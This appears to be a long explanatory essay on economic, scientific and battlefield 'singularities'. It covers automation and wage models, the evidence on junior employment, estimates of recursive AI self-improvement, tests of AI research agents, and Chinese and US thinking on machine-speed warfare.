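Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because computing power always has other uses. Total wages are at least as high as before AI, since a group of workers could always withdraw and produce things in the old way. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if people and machines compete for other scarce resources. This exception is serious because people need land and energy to live. Even with a comparative advantage in some task, they could earn less than they need to survive, just as a horse's work may be worth less than its feed.

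The other standard reply is that innovation creates tasks nobody has thought of yet. Chace counters that, according to US labour statistics, 90 per cent of people work in jobs that already existed in 1900. This supports his case less than he suggests, because if he is right, workers displaced in the twentieth century mostly found work in old occupations that grew, and people may not need new kinds of jobs to stay employed.

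In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break jobs down into elementary tasks, roughly the basic functions of the brain. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of old tasks, such as deciding what one wants, typing a request and judging the result. If machines can do all the elementary tasks, they can also do any new job that combines them.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

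Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and only people can do the tasks above it. This level rises exponentially. The model defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task people can. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

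Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. With one unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for output becomes

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital and A is general productivity. The wage is Y²(1 − Φ)²/A. With A = 1 and K = 10, this gives the following results.

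| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In the model, wages rise until machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. Between 70 and 91 per cent, wages lose the whole gain while output grows by half. At 91 per cent, so few tasks are left that some people go back to competing with machines, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn. Everyone still has a job, but Chace's mass unemployment would follow if that wage were too low to live on.

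The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, high returns encourage people to build more machines, which makes workers scarce again and pushes wages up. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If some tasks are always too hard for machines, Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9 per cent a year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and wages collapse if the share shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year. These thresholds depend on illustrative values for productivity and saving, so they are not forecasts.

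Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, all of which start with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and labour earning 66 per cent of income.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages nearly keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; growth reaches 18% a year |
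| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI dates come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. With the simulation's parameters, a collapse reduces wages to just over a third of their starting level.

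The results depend mostly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. The brain's finite computing power suggests that they do. But society may decide to keep some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Korinek and Suh also modeled deliberately delaying automation. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start to slow automation in year 14. Wages would keep rising, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of its potential output.

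Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, wages keep rising for a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks, and fall to the cost of machines for everyone else.

### Runaway growth with jobs, and lost jobs without growth

The two economic singularities can occur separately. In Nordhaus's simulation of runaway growth, wages rose steeply even as their share of income became tiny. Korinek and Suh get a similar result when machines also do research. Output and wages then both approach infinity at a finite date. Labour's share of income falls, but workers become very rich by today's standards, so this is a singularity only in the growth sense.

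Workers can also lose out when growth stays ordinary or stops. Korinek and Suh added to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and assigned it 10 per cent of income. With this change, even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, labour is no longer scarce after 25, and the economy eventually stagnates. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero while output grows at a steady rate set by the growth of computing.

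Growth can stay low because, as in Acemoglu's estimate, it depends on how much machines save, not on how many people they replace. If wages for some jobs came to 30 per cent of GDP, and machines did those jobs for 10 per cent less, the economy would gain only 3 per cent, once, but everybody in those jobs would be out of work. Whether they found new work would depend on what else machines could do cheaply.

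### Who owns the machines

If wages no longer distribute income, a person's income will depend on what they own. Chace thinks the owners of the machines would have a reason to share, because their assets would be worthless without customers. Hanson rejected a similar argument that appears in Chace's book. He wrote that an economy can do well if average demand grows, even if the typical person's demand falls. The owners could produce for one another, so they would not need the rest of the population as customers.

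In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), the futurist David Wood compares this problem with the better-known one of controlling a superintelligent AI. Most people lose their economic power at the economic singularity and their power to make decisions at the technological singularity. Wood thinks that the owners, even if they weren't bad people, would have good reason to fear one another, especially if a further advance could give one of them a brief advantage, and would put their own security before everyone else's welfare. He thinks that people must act before the owners can do without them, because afterwards they will have no leverage.

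How serious this is depends on how many people own the machines. If most people held shares in the machines, for example through pension funds, a fall in wages could leave them better off. Wood assumes in the bullet points that there would be few owners, without showing why ownership would become so concentrated.

One possible route is AI researcher Andrew Critch's "tech company singularity". *Tech company singularities* defines it as the moment when a technology company becomes able to lead the world in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, once its board and chief executive decide to. The company qualifies even if it never uses this ability, perhaps to avoid regulators. Critch's test applies to the whole company, including its staff, so a company might pass it before any AI system can do everything a person can. In 2021 he predicted that this would happen between 2030 and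 2035, and in April 2022 he revised the range to 2027–2033.

A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that an AI company would probably not beat established mining firms within a year, because mining also depends on work such as negotiating permits with governments. The company would do better to sell AI services to the miners and take a growing share of their profits. Established firms would then still lead their industries, but much of the income would go to the AI company. Someone who looked only at which companies lead each industry would miss the concentration that worries Wood.

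### Young workers and remote work

The best-known evidence that AI is already replacing workers comes from ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. An earlier version of the paper (2025) put the gap for young workers at 16 per cent.

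The 19 per cent is a difference between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. If employment in both groups starts at 100 and rises to 110 in the less exposed group, the gap puts the exposed group at 89. If employment in the less exposed group rises to 124 instead, the exposed group is still at 100 and has lost no jobs.

The 2025 version also found that the gap was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, which supports AI as the cause. The adjustment came mainly through employment rather than pay, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model everyone keeps working and only wages adjust. Employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries, so wages may fall only after hiring has slowed.

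Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are largely jobs that can be done from home. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to a passage quoted in Rentier Digital's *Remote work killed junior jobs, not AI*, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply when they accounted for remote work, and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained.

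The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) gives a plausible reason why remote work would hurt beginners most: they need more supervision than experienced staff and learn much of their job by watching colleagues. The timing also fits. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November.

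A study by the economist Joshua Mask points the same way. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), he found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work than in other occupations, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

Remote work may not explain everything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that their result held when they left out occupations that people can do remotely. The gap they found also kept widening until June 2026, long after the shift to remote work in 2020 and 2021, although the effects of poor training could build up slowly. Remote work and AI may also work together. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine, well-documented pieces, which made them easier for AI to take over.

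These studies cannot separate the two causes well because they mostly measure how exposed an occupation is to AI rather than how much employers use it. For this reason, the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on workplace AI use.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the economy might not be near a threshold. The gap affects one age group in some occupations, whereas Chace's singularity would have to affect experienced workers in nearly all occupations. The threshold could also be near even though job losses are not widespread. In the worked example from Korinek and Suh's model, wages with 75 per cent of tasks automated are past their peak but still higher than with 50 per cent automated. Nobody has measured the share of tasks machines can do today in a way that would locate the real economy on that wage curve.

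Chace's version is even harder to test with employment figures, because he expects nearly everyone to have a job until shortly before the avalanche. On his account, an earlier sign would be people having to change occupations more and more often as machines took over one kind of work after another. The payroll and hiring studies were not designed to measure these changes.

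## Research that no longer waits for researchers

The scientific variant of the singularity has no founding text, and "scientific singularity" is not an established term. David Donoho writes of a "reproducibility singularity", while *Postsingular Science* (2025) uses its title for the kind of science that might follow a technological singularity. Others see no need for a separate name, because they regard automated research as the technological singularity itself. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told Popular Science that once machines take over science and engineering, progress is so quick that people can't keep up. This is close to Good's original argument, since designing better machines is a kind of research.

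These writers expect research to stop depending on how fast researchers work, but for different reasons. Donoho credits better sharing between people, while others expect machines to do the research. Some worry mainly that people will no longer understand the results.

### Shared data, shared code and public scores

*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes the recent speed of AI progress to three practices that machine-learning researchers have adopted together, rather than to an "AI Singularity". Researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in public challenges, where everyone works on the same task and a leaderboard ranks the scores. Cloud services have made all this nearly effortless. A researcher who hears of a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes and then start changing it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

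He thinks a field needs all three practices. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest for better film recommendations, had public data and scores, but teams generally did not share their code, so others could not build on it. In much clinical research, patient data are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. Where data and code are open but there is no contest, researchers have no common score to improve.

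Donoho saw how fast a method can spread while working with a biologist on gene activity in single cells. At one meeting, they were still unsure whether to trust a new software package called Seurat. A few meetings later, the biologist told him that nobody would take their data seriously without it. Donoho examined the rival tools and concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to reuse. The example only partly favors frictionless research, because a convenient method can spread as fast as a good one.

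Donoho takes his criterion for dating a singularity from a chart in Kurzweil's book. The chart shows the time between notable events shrinking towards zero, and the singularity arrives when it reaches zero. Donoho applies this criterion to the time a field takes to adopt a new method and to the human effort needed to reproduce a computational result, which has fallen almost to zero in some fields. By this test, the singularity had already begun in 2023.

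Kurzweil's chart shows the time between innovations, and people can copy one innovation instantly and still wait years for the next. Suppose a researcher needs four weeks to reproduce a rival's result and two weeks to test an improvement. If reproduction becomes instant, she can test an improvement every two weeks instead of every six. Her pace triples, but only once, because copying time can't fall below zero. Donoho claims no more than a one-time speedup of this kind. He points out that a singularity in mathematics can be a break in behaviour without anything going to infinity, and he predicts neither mass unemployment nor human extinction.

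His explanation of AI's progress is harder to judge. He believes other methods would have done about as well as deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind current AI, if they had attracted the same money and contests. Scores did rise steadily in earlier contests for speech and face recognition, which used older techniques, but nobody can test how other methods would have done over the past decade with the same support.

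Donoho also predicted that companies would run out of money for ever larger models, because training costs could not rise another hundredfold. So far they have kept spending. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that AI companies are investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Donoho's second prediction, that secrecy would not protect the big laboratories for long, has been more accurate. The same paper cites an estimate from May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones.

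### Machines that do the research

The practices that Donoho describes suit machines as well as people. An AI system can download the data, change the code and read its score without asking anybody. Attempts to automate discovery are much older than these practices. *Creativity in AI* (2024) traces them to the 1970s, when early programs mainly searched for equations that fit a set of data. More recent systems attempt the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper.

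In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed as a threshold for this development AI that can do essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. He called it a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. His definition doesn't require the AI to think like a person or be good at anything else. He chose this ability because he thought it would be enough to cause explosive progress, since the machines could also work on better machines. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2060.

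The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano set a target that outsiders could check more easily. His Nobel Turing Challenge, as quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls for a highly autonomous AI system by 2050 whose science is indistinguishable in quality from that of the best human scientists, with some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

AI has already contributed to Nobel-winning work, but not autonomously. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) cites the 2024 chemistry prize, awarded to David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for protein design and structure prediction. Hassabis and Jumper's system, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. People chose that problem, built the system, and ran the contest, held since 1994, that demonstrated its accuracy. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in science, still finds AI most effective as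 a tool within research programmes that human scientists design and direct.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a more limited prospect in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to let biologists achieve in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise take them 50 to 100, which he called a "compressed 21st century". This is roughly a tenfold acceleration, enormous but not runaway. Amodei gave several reasons why intelligence alone would not change everything at once. Experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow, some data do not exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits also slow progress, for instance through the rules for clinical trials, and physics sets absolute limits. He thought AI would find ways around some of these obstacles in time.

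The covid vaccines show how much such obstacles matter. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in mid-January 2020. Donoho notes that they had vaccine candidates very soon afterwards, because the mRNA method lets them design a vaccine directly from a sequence. Vaccinating hundreds of millions of people then took about a year, most of it spent on testing, approval and manufacturing. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would hardly have sped this up. But experts had warned that a new vaccine takes at least a decade, so the slow steps can also go much faster when governments want them to.

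Building instruments may be harder to speed up. Physicists who need a larger particle collider have to wait until somebody pays for it and builds it, however good their theories are.

### Results that people cannot follow

Machines could also leave researchers behind by making discoveries that nobody can understand. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) warns of AI systems that store their discoveries in complex neural networks. The machines' knowledge could then grow far beyond human knowledge, which the paper describes as a route to the singularity.

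A network could predict the positions of the planets perfectly without anyone being able to extract from it a law like Kepler's or an explanation like Newton's gravity. Astronomers could use its predictions, but they would learn nothing from it about tides or spacecraft, which Newton's explanation also covers. *From Kepler to Newton* therefore recommends requiring AI systems to explain their models and discoveries in terms people understand.

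The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described such a world in *Nature* in 2000. In his story, nobody has submitted original research to a journal for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with enhanced minds, do experiments and pass their findings directly to one another. Journals for ordinary people publish second-hand accounts that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), which retells the story, objects that science is the art of explaining nature to humans, so there can be no science beyond human language.

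That objection settles what to call the machines' knowledge, but a hospital must still decide whether to use a drug that works for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and they could do so because they could see its effects. Machine discoveries that nobody understands are a greater problem when people also cannot test them independently.

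This version requires no acceleration, because knowledge could gradually move beyond what people can understand. It is also not obvious how to measure it or when to date it. *Quo Vadis?* mentions recent research suggesting that AI systems develop and use abstract concepts that people do not immediately understand. This is weak evidence of a lasting gap, since people may come to understand the concepts with more work.

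### Whether more research effort speeds up progress

If AI doubles the amount of research but ideas become harder to find, progress could either speed up or fade. The best-known evidence on how quickly this happens is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers. For decades, the density of computer chips doubled about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine, and estimated that it halves every 13 years across the US economy.

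At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. An AI system that doubled research effort once and stopped improving would make up for 13 years of decline. Progress would speed up at first and then slow down.

As in the growth models with automated ideas, the result can be different if progress keeps adding to research effort. Chan and colleagues apply the same kind of equation to AI research:

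dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software.
- E is research effort.
- λ says how much extra effort adds to progress.
- β says how quickly ideas become harder to find.

The growth rate of A is then E^λ/A^β. Doubling the effort E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and growth returns to its old rate once A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The software therefore doubles λ/β times before the growth rate falls back to where it was before effort doubled. Chan and colleagues call this ratio r.

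If AI does all the research, software twice as good amounts to twice as many researchers. When r is above 1, each doubling of research effort makes the software more than twice as good, which more than doubles the effort again. When r is below 1, each round improves the software less than the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles the efficiency of AI training.

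| Value of r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3¾ years |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 12 days | 1½ years |

The first two rows take β as 1. The last row uses averages from Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, AI progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The formula has a finite-time singularity after 19 months, but Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

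The averages come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three areas the plausible range extends well below 1. They had to use the number of people who published papers as a measure of research effort. Computing power was growing fast in the same years, so they may have credited researchers with gains that needed bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make r too low.

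### Experiments, data and waiting time

If AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, they could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, per day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible.

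But these researchers would also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how large the experiments have to be. If small tests reliably predict what will work in a large model, millions of AI researchers can try out ideas with little compute. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle, because they would make the largest models grow as fast as they reduced the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

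It is also unclear how much improvements in software can achieve if the computers stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the efficiency of algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the recent progress may therefore have depended on ever bigger computers.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another, although developers can also keep improving the same model. Data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from checking them, but progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

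### Two questions from unpublished papers

In most tests of AI research, an agent (an AI system that works through a task on its own) tries to improve its score on a fixed measure. Agents have beaten human experts in several such tests, for example at tuning small language models. But researchers also have to decide what is worth trying, what would count as an answer, and when to start again.

To test these abilities, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the papers had worked on the questions for months and could grade the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way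 to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agents also did all the engineering without help, including repairing machines that kept crashing, but they lacked judgement. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. The agent that worked on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

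The agents could also request reviews of their drafts from another AI system, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both human graders found the finished papers very hard to follow because they were badly written, not because they contained knowledge beyond human reach.

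Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, so the result does not depend on one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Their findings are still more informative than the success people often cite on the other side. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major AI conference, but its developers had submitted three papers and only one scored high enough. Conference reviewing is also erratic. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepts.

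The agents' weakness matters more for AI progress if that progress depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of it does. If Donoho is right that progress comes mostly from many people improving scores on shared tasks, today's agents could speed it up considerably. They would be much less useful in sciences that lack such tasks.

### What the companies report about themselves

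Most figures on automation inside AI companies come from the companies themselves. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. have collected several of them. The table also includes a survey by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

| Reported figure | Who reported it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Anthropic, about itself | Amount of code |
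| AI completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year | Anthropic, about itself | Share of work |
| Engineers added about 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, about itself | Amount of code |
| Staff felt about 4 times as productive with the model Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, from a staff survey | Opinion |
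| Technical workers felt 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | METR, from a survey | Opinion |
| Coding agents' share of research computing grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, about itself, in July 2026 | Use of computers |

None of these figures measures how fast research advances. Engineers can add more code without making more discoveries, and a company may spend heavily on agents because it expects them to become useful. The 26 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

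Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, the gain would be modest, because the bottleneck argument about economic growth applies to research too. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But the share has risen quickly, and each further percentage point adds more speed than the last.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

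Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress if companies added no staff or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their calculation follows one round of the loop. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that doubling research effort doubles this efficiency, because both have roughly tripled annually in recent years. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15 per cent.

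They then estimated how much each point had added. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. At the start of that period, nobody had shown clearly that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff is accurate, each point added about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would mean about 4 per cent per point.

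On this estimate, the loop does not sustain itself yet. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. The estimate is also rough, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues write that AI has not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the same work, so their view is not independent confirmation.

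If the loop did become self-sustaining, other sciences might benefit little at first. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to start in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. The acceleration could also be brief if AI can improve only some of the processes that go into training a model, because the others would become the bottleneck.

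The current speed of progress is a poor guide to how close the threshold is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, as for an epidemic. Above the threshold of 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If the number were 1.1, an improvement's effect would take about seven cycles to double, or three and a half years at two cycles a year. AI could therefore pass the threshold long before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress can also be fast below it, for example because companies keep buying computers.

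Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, METR published a small study on the chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a strong forecasting record. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Part of the gap may arise because these forecasts are about different events. An AI system could, for example, build its successor without human help but take as long as people do.

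## Combat too fast for human command

The battlefield singularity is the point at which combat moves so fast that human commanders cannot keep up and hand most decisions to machines. It depends on whether an enemy leaves enough time for a person to make a decision. The machines need only be much faster than officers and good enough to use. Each army speeds up for fear that the other will, but the time missiles and aircraft take to reach their targets limits how fast combat can become.

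### A Chinese speculation

Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College in Nanjing, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), introduced the idea to Chinese military writing. On 18 March 2016 he published an article on China Military Online, an official news site, about how AI would change the rules of war. Chen expected AI and the integration of people with machines to speed up combat until it reached a "singularity", when the human brain could no longer handle the changing situation and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Scharre translates this central passage in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

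English readers learned of the idea mainly from Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In her summary, intelligent machines would do most of the fighting while people remained planners, administrators and commanders. People would move from being "in the loop", taking part in each decision, to being "on the loop", supervising and keeping the final authority. That authority might mean little in practice, because Chen assumes that people can no longer follow the fight.

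The title of Kania's report gave the singularity more prominence than it had in China. She attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers" and described the PLA as still speculating and experimenting, with no formal AI strategy and no agreed theory of AI in war. Kania (2021) still described the PLA as exploring new concepts.

Intelligentized warfare, in which AI is as central as information networks are today, has much stronger official backing. Chinese doctrine treats it as the third stage of modernization, after mechanization and the adoption of information technology. Xi Jinping called for faster progress towards it in 2017, and it appears in the 2019 defence white paper and the 14th Five-Year Plan. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found that the PLA had published no official guidance on how to fight this way and that definitions of the term were deliberately vague,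 so a Chinese officer can support intelligentized warfare and still want people to make the decisions.

Writers outside China sometimes confuse individual authors' forecasts with state policy. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025), for example, attributes Chen's passage to the Chinese defence ministry, although its own footnote names Chen.

### The lesson of AlphaGo

Chen's article appeared three days after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, finished its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo won four games to one. Kania reports that the match prompted high-level PLA seminars and that influential strategists took it as proof that AI could be integral to military decisions. One commentary likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander.

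The comparison between Go and war is weak. Go players can see the whole board, know all the rules and take turns, while an enemy in war hides, deceives and does not wait. AlphaGo also won by finding better moves, in games where each player had hours to think. The match was therefore evidence that a machine might exceed a commander's judgement, but hardly evidence about the speed of combat, on which Chen's singularity depends.

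A later program, AlphaZero, learned Go only by playing against itself and then beat AlphaGo. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) describes an argument in the PLA's newspaper that AI could likewise learn to fight future wars without studying human ones. AlphaZero could practise this way because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from each move, but nobody has a simulator that shows exactly what would follow from each action in a war.

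The hope is still understandable, because an army with little combat experience has more to gain than others from a machine that can generate its own experience. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and Kania notes that the PLA has struggled to make its training realistic.

### Hyperwar and loss of control

In July 2017, a few months before Kania's report, the retired US Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain published the article *On Hyperwar*. As quoted by the American Security Project, they defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

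Husain and Allen later defined hyperwar more loosely. In *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, they wrote that hyperwar results from fast intelligence analysis and AI support for commanders, and that AI might also take over decision-making. By this definition, a war could be a hyperwar even if people still made every important decision. They urged the United States to invest so that it could benefit from the change. At the time, Husain ran an AI company, SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board, so both had a financial interest in that advice.

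Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses the Chinese term as a warning. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he accepts that letting machines run the battlefield would bring clear competitive advantages, but thinks the effects could be catastrophic. His book extends the warning from single engagements to whole wars, which people might still choose to start but lose the ability to limit or to end when they want.

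| Author | Term | What people lose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Singularity on the battlefield | Most decisions in combat, though not final authority | No date |
| Allen and Husain | Hyperwar | Nearly all decisions in the cycle, or on their later account perhaps only some | No date, but they expect it to come |
| Scharre | Battlefield singularity | Control over how a war spreads and ends | Several decades away, if it happens |

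Scharre gave his timetable in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. CNAS announced the interview in December 2025 in *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), promising an explanation of why "we are hurtling toward" a battlefield singularity. That wording is more dramatic than anything in his estimate of several decades.

### Why speed wins battles

The argument for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a cycle. A fighter observes the situation, orients himself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. His action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Military writers call this the OODA loop, after the initials of the four steps.

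Suppose one side needs 60 seconds for a cycle and the other needs 20. By the time the slower side fires at a gun it has spotted, the faster side has acted three times and may have moved the gun. The slower side can make sensible decisions and still lose, because the situation has changed by the time it acts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to exploit this speed advantage in the mid-2000s with a program called Deep Green, which would have predicted how a battle might develop and compared the commander's options. According to Kania, PLA researchers studied it closely.

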